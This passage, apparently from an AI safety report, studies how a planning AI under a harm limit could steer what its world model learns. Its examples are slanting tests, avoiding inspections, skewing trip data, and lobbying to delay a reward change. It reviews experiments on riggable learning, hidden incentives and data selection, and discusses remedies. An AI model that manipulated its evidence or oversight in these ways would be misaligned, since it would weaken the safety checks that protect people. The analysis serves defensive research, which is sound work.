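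Xu and colleagues propose designing the set of hypotheses so that no available belief can justify an unsafe action. The designers could, for example, exclude every hypothesis under which B has a harm rate below 5%. But they would already have to know that B is dangerous, and if they were wrong, the learner could never discover it.

Good task performance would be a poor reason to keep a model. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when misspecified models survive if agents are judged by the payoffs they actually earn. A developer who judged warehouse models by delivery times might prefer the single rate to separate rates because the single rate opens B, which separate rates correctly shut.

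### Reweighting the data to the intended use

The designers could keep the single rate but weight the records differently. Let v be B's share of trips in the use they care about. They would weight each record from B by v ÷ w and each record from A by (1 − v) ÷ (1 − w). This replaces w with v in the divergence, so the fitted rate becomes 1% + 19% × v. If 20% of the data comes from B and the designers want the two areas to count equally, each record from B counts 2.5 times and each record from A counts 0.625 times. The fitted rate is then 10.5%, which shuts B.

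The remedy depends on who defines the intended use. If the designers take it to be the planner's own recent behaviour, v equals w, all the weights are one, and the fitted rate stays at 4.8%. For deciding whether to enter B, the relevant value is v = 100%, which gives the correct rate of 20% for B but greatly overstates the risk in A. If the designers refit the model for each decision, they are in effect using separate rates again.

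Reweighting also can't make up for data the planner never collected. If there are no trips in B, the weight v ÷ w is undefined. If only five of 1,000 trips are in B, equal weighting makes each of them count 100 times. There is a 33% chance that none of the five involves a bump, which would lower the fitted rate to about 0.5%. That result would help the planner, but the planner couldn't rely on it. The designers could guard against it by requiring a minimum number of trips in B before they use the reweighted rate, and keeping B shut until then.

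### Checking the fit in each area

Someone could compare the model's predictions with the record instead of changing it. The total is the wrong thing to compare, as these figures for 1,000 trips show.

| Area | Trips | Bumps predicted | Bumps recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 38 | 8 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 1,000 | 48 | 48 |

The model predicts the total exactly because the learner fitted it to the total, but it predicts only a quarter of the bumps in B. Checking each area separately would reveal the error long before 200 trips. At the true rate, 20 trips in B produce four bumps on average. If the rate were 4.8%, the chance of four or more would be only 1.4%.

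Such a check can limit the harm from a planner that first builds up a good record. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips in A, which bring the fitted rate down to 1%, and then switches to B. Under the single-rate model, it could make about 267 trips in B, with about 53 bumps, before the fitted rate reached 5%. A check on B alone would usually raise the alarm after about ten trips and two bumps, because a 1% rate would produce two or more bumps in ten trips only 0.4% of the time. The check helps only if the alarm shuts B automatically or alerts someone who can.

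The check needs a record of where each trip took place and sensors that detect harm about equally well in every area. It can use finer divisions than the model does, so it could compare hours within B without anyone rebuilding the model. But it can still miss a division nobody thought to test. Testing many divisions also produces false alarms. With 200 combinations of place and time and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, a correct model would trigger about two alarms per round of checks.

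Checking past predictions cannot test the model in places the robot has never been. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a hypothesis has zero weighted divergence whenever it is right in every situation the policy visits. After 1,000 trips in A and none in B, a rate of 1% fits the record perfectly, although the true rate in B is 20 times as high. The designers would have to require trial trips in B, at low speed or with a padded robot, before letting the planner rely on that rate.

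## Arguments about when a planner would have reason to steer

Padding the record with empty laps of area A would loosen the harm limit on area B, but a planner would drive those laps only if they scored well on its own objective. They would do so only if the planner's horizon extends past a revision of the world model, the planner can foresee how its observations will affect that revision, and its objective counts what it may do afterwards. "Motive" here means only that steering would score higher than the alternatives, so showing that a planner has a motive to steer doesn't show that a trained system has learned to do it.

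*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for such motives. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. The paper uses diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward, though such a path doesn't prove that the goal exists. For the warehouse robot, the path runs from the decision to listen, through the recording, the revised model and the harm limit, to a later trip through the side passage and the time it saves.

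A second rule from the same paper is that when data can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. A planner without a harm limit fits this rule, since misleading data could only lead it to worse choices. With a harm limit, the data also affect the reward by determining which actions the limit blocks, whatever the planner would have chosen, so the planner can gain from less informative data.

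### What a test is worth to the planner

Suppose again that the loading ramp has a 30% chance of being weak and the harm limit is 5%. Using the ramp is worth 10 to the planner, the fallback route is worth 4, and any test costs 1. If a test has a chance q of clearing the ramp, ordering it is worth

10q + 4(1 − q) − 1 = 3 + 6q

Any test with more than one chance in six of clearing the ramp therefore beats going straight to the fallback.

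| Test | Chance of clearance | Worth to the planner | Weak ramps cleared per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.00 | 0 |
| Crack inspection | 0% | 3.00 | 0 |
| Scan | 66% | 6.96 | 3.0 |
| Perfect | 70% | 7.20 | 0 |
| Most favourable possible | 73.7% | 7.42 | 3.7 |

The last row uses the ceiling on clearance calculated earlier. A perfect test gains the planner 3.20 over the fallback, and slanting the test adds only 0.22. So about 94% of the possible gain comes from finding out whether the ramp is sound, which the designers also want to know. Small differences in cost could easily matter more than the slant. If the perfect test cost 1.25 instead of 1, the planner would do slightly better with the scan.

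Using the ramp every day would make honest learning even more valuable. Over 100 days, a perfect test gains 419, but the slant still adds only 0.22, because a weak ramp injures someone on its first use and the learner then shuts it. A busy side passage harms someone on only one crossing in five, so it would stay open for five crossings on average. With the same payoffs, the most favourable test would add about 6 to an honest gain of 359, or 120 if the sensors missed the harm.

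Other changes to the example favour steering. With a 20% harm limit, the crack inspection clears the ramp 85% of the time and is worth 8.10, more than the perfect test. Private information matters even more. With the same payoffs, the planner that was 98% sure of fumes in the storage bay would value the shelf check at 8.94 and a full inspection at 3.06, which is less than the fallback, so all of its gain would come from misleading the learner.

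The example also assumes that the planner values a trip over a weak ramp as much as any other trip. Suppose instead that each injury subtracts D from a trip's value. The slanted test differs from the perfect one only in clearing some weak ramps. A trip over one of those ramps is now worth 10 − D, and the fallback is worth 4, so the planner prefers the perfect test if D is more than 6. The motive to slant the test therefore depends on a gap between the harm limit and the planner's objective. Such a gap is common in designs that use a limit because their designers don't trust the objective to handle harm.

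### Freezing the model or ignoring its revisions

Developers could freeze the model while a plan runs, so that a scan this morning couldn't open the ramp until the plan ended. If the objective also ended there, the scan would be worth 3 and the fallback 4, so the planner would neither steer nor test. If the objective counted later plans, freezing would only postpone the payoff. A rolling horizon has the same problem. If a planner looks a week ahead and developers retrain its model monthly, the next revision is beyond the horizon for about three weeks, then within it for a week. Developers would have to end the horizon at the retraining date.

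Freezing the model also delays learning about harm. A robot that crossed a busy passage every day of a 30-day plan would harm someone about six times, whereas a learner that updated daily would rule out the passage after the first harm. A frozen model therefore needs a separate way to stop the plan.

Another option is to let the model change but leave those changes out of the planner's calculations. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes agents with two diagrams. In the "learning world", the agent acts, records what it observes and learns from the record. In the "planning world", which the system can rebuild at every step, the latest model predicts the whole future and nothing is learned. The planner finds the best action in the planning world, and the system carries it out in the real one. Holtman mainly uses this separation for stop buttons and changes of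 goal. If pressing the stop button has no effect in the planning world, the planner has no direct reason to guard the button. Even Holtman's ordinary planner, which lacks those safety features, treats the current world model as permanent.

Such a planner would treat a scan of the ramp as a loss of 1 that changes nothing, so it would have no reason to order any test, slanted or honest. On the numbers above, the design gives up a gain of 3.20 to remove an incentive to slant the test worth 0.22. Holtman adds exploration separately, as occasional random actions, and lists unsafe exploration among the ways these agents could still fail. In the warehouse, the designers could recover the benefit of honest learning by scheduling the tests themselves instead of letting the planner choose them.

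A planner that judges the future by its current standard may still have reason to steer if it foresees that the standard will change. Everitt and colleagues show this with a simulated agent that should gather diamonds but starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks, an error that visiting the user corrects. If the agent judges its plans by the current function but foresees that a corrected one would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that leaves this change out of its plans doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds. In the warehouse, the equivalent of this second agent is a planner that uses today's model and assumes it will govern everything the planner does later.

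Ignoring revisions has drawbacks, as Holtman (2020) shows in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* with a simulated car factory. The agent's first reward function favours petrol cars, and after six steps people replace it with one that favours electric cars. An ordinary agent with enough influence lobbies to delay the change, sometimes forever. Holtman's agent, which provably acts as though its reward function will never change, doesn't lobby. But it may build new petrol-car machinery just before the change and never use it. It also skips maintenance on the electric-car machinery, which then breaks soon after the agent starts to need it. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps paying out a subsidy until the day the policy ends. Adding a penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars makes the agent maintain that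 machinery. A warehouse planner with the same blindness might plan a month of deliveries through a passage that its world model will treat as closed after tomorrow's data.

The blindness may also be incomplete. In a second simulation, Holtman's agent still lobbied when its influence was in a middle range. The guarantees in both papers also require that the updated reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. The equivalent condition for a world model, that it affect the world only through the planner's actions, could easily fail in a warehouse. Suppose a light over the side passage turns green whenever the model clears the passage. The model could learn from past trips that silent recordings tend to come before green lights, and the planner would then assign value to listening even though its calculations don't include model revisions.

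### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Training on a fixed dataset is central to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero released in June 2026 and revised in July. The core of the proposal is Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and is meant to have no goals. The proposal also includes the guardrail described earlier, which withholds a prediction that would raise the odds of harm too much. The paper supports the design with proofs and informal arguments, not experiments.

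The first step in training is to rewrite the source material. If a driver writes that the side passage is quiet, the dataset records that the driver wrote it, not that the passage is quiet. Only measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. The predictor then learns to approximate the posterior P₀(y | x, Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the fixed set of n records, x is the context of a question and y is the statement being assessed.

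The training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must not favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, but it gets no reward for causing them.

The formal definition uses a reshuffling σ, which swaps futures that are equally likely under the prior and leaves the past unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ. The exact posterior has this property. A partly trained predictor usually won't, so the paper's condition applies instead to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike.

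In one of the paper's examples, a point moves one step left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range makes itself correct, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the predictor gives. A predictor could therefore push the point towards +5 from both sides. Consequence-invariance rules that out, because any pull at one position requires an equal and opposite pull at its mirror image across zero. It still allows a pull towards zero, which is equal and opposite on the two sides.

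The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training begins, of any group of predictors with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 risky turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, though, and the paper says that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. The argument is also much weaker for the loading ramp, where a single wrong clearance can injure someone. The paper excludes harms from honest,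 uncoordinated mistakes.

According to the paper, attempts to manipulate future data earn no reward in the current training run, because that run's dataset is already fixed. This argument is convincing for the predictor. If the predictor skewed its forecasts so that convenient data would be collected later, its training would not reinforce that behavior.

But the paper lets developers add observations made after deployment to a larger dataset for a later run. It also excludes two topics from its scope. One is the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The other is the possibility that someone engineers the data collection so that even an honest posterior leads to harm, which the paper describes as difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. A steering planner falls under both exclusions because it is an agent that relies on the predictor and selects the data for a purpose.

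A further requirement, that the data become fully informative in the limit, offers limited protection because it covers only what is observable. The paper defines this as what the data collection has some chance of recording, plus anything that follows from those records. If the planner never sends the robot near the side passage, the traffic there can fall outside the requirement.

### What a planner behind the predictor could still gain

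Suppose this predictor guards the warehouse planner and gives the ramp a 30% chance of being weak. All three conditions for a motive can still hold. The planner may plan past the next training run and count the deliveries it makes afterwards. An honest predictor may also be easier for it to anticipate than a dishonest one, because Bayes' rule determines how an honest predictor should respond to each scan. Consequence-invariant training removes the predictor's stake in its answers but doesn't change the planner's objective. The paper notes that a system combining an untrusted agent with its guardrail may be agentic even if the predictor isn't.

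The planner's choice of observations may affect predictions before the next training run, because the context x in P₀(y | x, Dₙ) counts as evidence just as the dataset Dₙ does. If the guardrail includes this morning's scan in the context, a clean result lowers the predicted harm immediately. The designers could keep new observations out of the context, but then the robot couldn't respond to new safety information until the next run.

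So the planner still has an incentive to steer, though an honest predictor limits what it can achieve. If both have the same information, the planner can gain at most the 3.42 calculated above, nearly all of it from honest learning. If the planner has information about the fumes that the predictor lacks, the incentive to mislead is as strong as before. The design does remove a different danger, which is that a predictor trained on delivery times could learn to predict that the ramp is safe without any help from the planner.

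An honest predictor could also help the designers choose tests. The paper requires it to answer questions about interventions, so they could ask how likely the robot would be to end up on a weak ramp if the robot ordered a particular test. A 5% limit on that probability would permit the scan, the perfect test and the most favourable test, but choosing the test with the lowest probability would select the perfect one. The paper already requires explicit, audited criteria for choices made outside the predictor, such as which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to release. The designers could require the same for the choice of tests.

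### Reinforcement that teaches a planner not to look

A planner might also learn to avoid evidence without foreseeing anything. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to pursue an instrumental goal. Ordinary reinforcement, which makes an action more common when it turns out better than expected, might be enough.

Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about human psychology, describes how reinforcement could discourage people from checking for bad news. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual cortex that learned from such rewards would learn not to recognise lions. The parts of the brain that form perceptions therefore presumably learn in some other way. But turning your head to check whether a yellowish blob is a lion is an action, and reinforcement can discourage actions. The post suggests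 that this is why people who fear they are behind on their taxes avoid opening their budgeting program, even though they can't train themselves to believe that the taxes are done.

A separately learned world model has the same weakness. Even if the learner is trained only on prediction errors, the planner's training still rewards or punishes the decision to look. Suppose the planner's reward doesn't count injuries, and the ramp from earlier has a 3% chance of being weak, which the limit already allows. Using the ramp untested earns 10. A perfect inspection first earns 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 4 − 1 = 8.82 on average. Training on these rewards would make inspections rarer without acting on the learner directly. Most of the difference is the 1 point deducted for inspecting. Without that deduction, the difference would be only 0.18, which noise in the rewards might hide for a long time.

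When the ramp starts out forbidden, the same training could teach the planner to test it, because a perfect test is worth 7.20 and the fallback is worth 4. But training has to credit the decision to test with the reward that follows once the ramp is cleared. If the developers credit each action only with that day's reward and revise the model monthly, every test looks like a loss and training discourages all of them. Training could again favor planners that account for later rewards if the developers also keep whichever planner delivers the most over several months.

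Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* responds to several objections from readers. One commenter argues that reinforcement learning compares actions in a given situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, so a good learner benefits from knowing the lion is there. When the situation is uncertain, the best policy depends on accurate Bayesian beliefs. The commenter thinks people leave tax letters unopened because opening them really is painful, not because their learning is faulty. The blog's author largely accepts the point about ideal reasoners but doubts that brains are ideal. As an example, the author describes being on a diet and checking a friend's kitchen counter for brownies by looking only at the edge, where they were least likely to be.

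This objection is weaker against a planner under a harm limit. An agent that is free to act on its beliefs can ignore unwelcome news, so information never lowers the reward it expects unless gathering it uses up reward. The planner can't ignore a bad inspection, because the limit will force it to close the ramp. Even an ideal Bayesian planner would therefore skip the inspection in the 3% case if its objective didn't count injuries.

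Other commenters argued that long-run consequences correct the problem, since being eaten is far worse than being frightened. On this view, people neglect their taxes because the penalty may take years to arrive. The author replies that someone who checks the price of Bitcoin daily and never sells doesn't start seeing red arrows as green, even though they get no final correction, so something other than eventual consequences must be protecting perception. In the ramp example, consequences would correct the planner if they affected its reward and were large enough. If the ramp has a 3% chance of being weak, inspecting it increases the planner's expected reward once an injury would reduce that reward by more than about 39.

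One commenter suggested that the brain separately rewards the circuits that direct visual attention for noticing anything scary or exciting, whereas the decision to open an email depends on how well life is going in general. Another proposed that evolution made a possible lion scarier than a visible one, so that checking brings relief. Designers could copy the second idea by penalizing the planner for using an uninspected ramp. In the 3% example, any penalty above 1.18 would make the inspection worthwhile, though the designers would still have to specify what counts as a proper inspection.

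A trained planner's goal is also uncertain. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes agents whose world model is separate from their value function, a learned estimate of future reward. An update rule adjusts the value function whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected. The agent then pursues whatever its value function ranks highly, which may not be reward itself. The essay criticises experts who talk as if such agents plan to maximise future reward, and cites the paper by Armstrong and colleagues on learning reward functions as an example. It also suggests that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit for it, because the update rule has nothing to adjust once predictions are accurate.

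A warehouse planner might therefore come to value fast deliveries, or quiet minutes at the entrance to the side passage, because good days tended to follow them. If it values fast deliveries, the three conditions determine whether it has a motive to steer. If it values quiet minutes, it would collect silent recordings for their own sake, without anticipating any effect on the harm limit, and the learner would receive the same slanted selection.

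## Controlled experiments on steering what is learned

Researchers have used simulations to test whether a learning system learns to steer when steering is rewarded, and whether selected data change a separate model. One group has run a similar test on people. None of these experiments gave a planner a harm limit that it could loosen, so each tests only part of how a planner's actions could loosen such a limit.

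### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues explain riggable learning with the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent first and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in and is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

If the parents agree on a career but the child doesn't know which, the learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. In an intermediate case, each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". The child expects a 50% chance of banking whoever they ask, so no policy changes the average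 conclusion. But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.

Formally, a learning process is uninfluenceable if its probability for a reward function R after a complete history h can be written as

P(R | h) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

In uninfluenceable learning, the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment. Uninfluenceable learning is never riggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being selected, but the agent is now rewarded for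 losing, which is much easier than winning.

To see what a learning agent would do, Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a grid of 12 squares. Money lies one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives equal weight to both reward functions. The experimenters counted the mother's answer as correct. The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

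| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its true reward | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

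In the first row, the mother's answer is certain in advance, so the agent could go straight to the money. But its reward function changes only once the answer is in its history, so it spends four extra steps collecting her advice. In the second row, asking would commit the agent to medicine. By not asking, it can still count half the value of the money, and it calculates its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward function, it receives only the 0.1 penalty for taking one step.

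The third row shows that being unriggable is not enough. When the parents agree, asking the father works as well as asking the mother and earns 5.2 on average. When they disagree, the agent pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 2.45.

The remedy in the last column is to make the goal depend on what the learning process would have concluded under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal written in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence that goal. An agent told to pursue the goal that will be there in an hour can write its own. An agent told to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by writing a new one. In the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the agent pursued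 whatever she would have said, whether or not it asked her.

These results concern a reward function, and only some of them apply to a world model. The grid agent gained from adopting an easy goal because the learned goal also defined success. A world model's conclusions don't change the planner's objective, so a false conclusion benefits the planner only through a constraint such as a harm limit. A learner that meets the conditions of the expected-posterior theorem is also uninfluenceable, but the single-rate model of areas A and B is riggable because the planner can change the fitted rate by choosing what share of its trips to make in B.

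The agent that asked nobody is the closest parallel to the planner under a harm limit, which had reason not to inspect the ramp when the ramp had only a 3% chance of being weak. The agent learned to ask nobody by trial and error, through Q-learning, in a world with only 36 combinations of location and belief. So the experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover the value of avoiding evidence, at least when the result counts toward its reward.

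A counterfactual world model would contain what the learner would have learned from the designers' default trips. If the default split trips evenly between A and B, the fitted rate would be 10.5% and B would stay shut, whatever the planner did. Finding out what those trips would have recorded is difficult. In the grid, the agent either knew what the mother would say or could go and ask her. In a warehouse, the designers might have to run the default trips on some days. The default also has to be a good one, since never inspecting the ramp would leave the learner with its prior.

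*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a related definition that experimenters could try to measure. A system has an incentive to influence a reward function towards some version if that version is the most likely final one under any optimal policy, but not when the system does nothing. This definition would be too broad if applied directly to the warehouse, because honest inspection would count as influence. The ramp stays forbidden if the planner does nothing, and a perfect test would most likely clear it. Comparing the planner with a fixed schedule of tests, rather than with doing nothing, would isolate steering better.

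### Selection among learners

The grid agent's reward depended directly on what it learned. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system would also change its future data when its training gave it no credit for doing so. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system causes. For example, a news service that predicts clicks can become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it, however long it trained.

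In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Training credited each action only with its immediate reward, so the agent was supposed to defect every time, and with ordinary training it almost always learned to.

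Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each comparison used the reward on the latest step, which included the benefit of having cooperated on the step before. More frequent comparisons made cooperation more common. Cooperation appeared even with a comparison after every step, probably because a learner that cooperates on one step has usually cooperated on the previous step too.

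A system that only made predictions behaved in the same way. It had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other on the next step. Ordinary training did not produce systems that exploited this, but selection among learners did.

Selection among learners isn't always necessary. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent that valued only immediate reward also came to cooperate most of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. But Krueger and colleagues had to start the agent in a particular state with an invented memory of defecting. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

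As a remedy, they moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperated then passed the benefit to whichever learner arrived next, and gained nothing over its rivals. This cut cooperation to near the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and a comparison after every step. With rotation, none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating.

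The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. Selecting the most accurate of 20 networks every ten steps improved accuracy but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The faster change appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%. Below that, the selected networks caused less change than the others. Rotating the networks among groups of readers made no noticeable difference to the shift. Krueger and colleagues think this remedy was unsuitable here because the groups came to differ, so the best predictions for one group could be wrong for another.

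The experiments support the earlier suggestion that keeping the most productive planners could favour steering even if each planner's training ignores the future. Suppose a company runs 20 similar warehouses, each with its own planner and world model, and every month copies the planners that made the most deliveries. A planner whose behaviour happens to loosen its harm limit would deliver more, so the company would copy it, even though its plans never took that effect into account. Rotating the planners among the warehouses would remove that advantage. So would training one world model on data from every warehouse, because all the planners would then work under the same loosened limit. Neither measure would tighten the limit again, and the news simulation suggests that rotation could fail if the warehouses differ much.

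Krueger and colleagues' systems changed the world, whereas a planner that picks where to listen changes only the sample. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect what they predict, distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes, from concept shift, in which the relationship between cases and outcomes changes. Extra trips through area A cause a covariate shift, because the risk in each area stays the same. If forklift drivers began to avoid a passage because the robot used it, that would be a concept shift. The news simulation contained both, so its results don't show how large an effect covariate shift alone would have.

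Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that language models can change how they explore during training in ways that affect what they learn.

### Chosen data and separately trained models

The experiments so far tested whether a system learns to influence its data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether one model's choice of data can change another model. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, they found that it can, even when the options look the same.

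The researchers fine-tuned copies of models that handle both images and text to answer "owl" to questions about animal preferences. These copies became curators. Each of 8,000 photographs had a caption written by a person and came in eight versions that differed slightly in cropping, brightness, colour and compression. For the training set, the researchers kept the version of each photograph that made its caption most probable according to the curators. Neither the photographs nor the captions had anything to do with owls. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the original models on the selected pairs and asked them 128 questions, without images, each with eight animals to choose from.

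In Qwen3-VL, the owl curators' students chose owls 39.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the neutral curators' students. In three other models the increase was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, although the probability assigned to owls rose relative to the other animals in all four. Kim and colleagues also trained students on versions picked at random, with as many pictures changed as the owl curators had changed. In 235 of 240 comparisons, the owl curators' student favoured owls more than the student trained on the random selection did.

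An auditor would have had trouble spotting the selection. Simple classifiers given the image settings or the image content were 50% to 60% accurate at telling which curators had made a choice, where guessing would be 50% accurate. This is worrying for a warehouse where people review the data between batches, because they might find nothing odd about any record or the whole collection.

But the curators and students always began as copies of the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a preference would pass between unrelated networks. The effect may depend on that shared origin, which many warehouse systems wouldn't have. A warehouse system would resemble the experiment more closely if its developers had fine-tuned the planner and the world model from one network. The curators also didn't choose pictures in order to spread their preference, and a preference for owls is very different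 from a lower estimate of harm. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selected data can change a model, but not the claim that a planner would select data in order to change one.

Data that an agent gathers itself can also make a model more accurate. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games. They used DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model from recorded experience and trains its policy entirely on that model's predictions. One agent collected its own data as it learned, while others learned only from a recording of that agent's experience.

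The agents that learned from recordings generally did worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of new data to correct the world model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy steers the agent there. An agent that collects its own data soon records what really happens, and the model improves where the policy was exploiting it. An agent with a fixed recording keeps the error and may base a whole plan on it. In a simple maze, the squares on the final route of the agent that collected its own data had a median of 650 visits in the training data. For the two agents that learned from the recording, the medians were 54.5 and 37, and neither agent reached the goal.

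When an agent's own experience made up 10% of the data, its performance usually recovered to that of the self-taught agent. If the agent collected data only when its model predicted the agent's own routes poorly, it needed about 6% on average. Recordings of only skilled behaviour were worse than mixed ones because they covered fewer situations.

This is evidence against the idea that a planner's influence on its data must make the model more permissive. A planner that acts on a false prediction of safety will tend to reveal the error. In the warehouse, someone may get hurt before the model is corrected, and the correction depends on the sensors recording the injury. The harm limit also makes the correction one-sided, because a robot that stays out of a passage can't discover that the passage is safe. A planner that ignores its effect on the learner would therefore tend to end up with a model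 that overestimates the risk in places the robot never visits. This assumes that the model estimates the risk in each place separately. The agents in Chen and colleagues' tasks were unconstrained, so the experiment didn't test the one-sided case.

A similar correction occurs when the separate model scores text instead of predicting movement. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), a small language model learned to write answers that score well with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like them. Such training tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so Wolf and colleagues collected new answers from the trained language model, had a much larger model label the better answer in each pair, and retrained the reward model on the labelled pairs. They repeated this for four rounds.

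The reward model became harder to exploit with each round, because the new data contained the answers it had overrated. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth. Keeping the data from every round worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest round's data. Keeping old data also limited the harm in the earlier calculation for areas A and B.

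The labels came from a model that the language model could not influence. A warehouse has similarly independent labels only if its sensors detect harm reliably wherever the planner sends the robot. The cameras in the earlier example were not reliable at night.

In both experiments, training rewarded the agent for scoring well under the current model, not for the state of the next one. The experiments therefore show what happens when a planner exploits a model's errors without trying to preserve them. A planner whose objective included deliveries made after the next update might learn to avoid data that would correct a useful error. An experimenter could test this by repeating Wolf and colleagues' procedure and crediting each round of behaviour with the scores from later rounds.

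### People who choose the sample

A planner that knows more than the learner can choose a test because of the result it is likely to give. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) had people play both roles, using a simplified model by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, whose theory of sample selection is discussed earlier.

Each round had two bins, each equally likely to hold 50 red balls or 50 blue ones. A project was worth one point for every red ball, for a total of 0, 50 or 100. A "researcher" chose which bin to open, and an "evaluator" saw its colour and decided whether to carry out the project. Carrying it out meant giving up a sure income of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earned 100 points if the project went ahead and nothing otherwise. In the first 30 rounds, the researcher chose without knowing either bin's colour. In the next 30, the researcher privately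 learned the colour of one bin before choosing.

A researcher with this information does best by opening the known bin if it is red and the other bin if it is blue. The 18 people who played researchers did this 83.9% of the time, and a third of them did it in every round. So most of them selected evidence for its likely effect once they could, without being told to.

This selection changes how evaluators should interpret the results. If researchers always follow the strategy, the chance of a red result rises from 50% to 75%, but the average value of a project with a red result falls from 75 to 67. The average after a blue result falls from 25 to 0, because a researcher would show a blue bin only if both were blue. An evaluator with 70 points at stake should therefore stop accepting after red, and one with 10 points at stake should stop accepting after blue.

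The evaluators adjusted too little for the researcher's private information. After a red result with 70 points at stake, they accepted 51% of the time when the researcher had chosen blindly and 46% when the researcher had private information. After a blue result with 10 points at stake, the rates were 60% and 43%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This table gives each side's expected points, which Degan and colleagues calculated from how often people made each choice.

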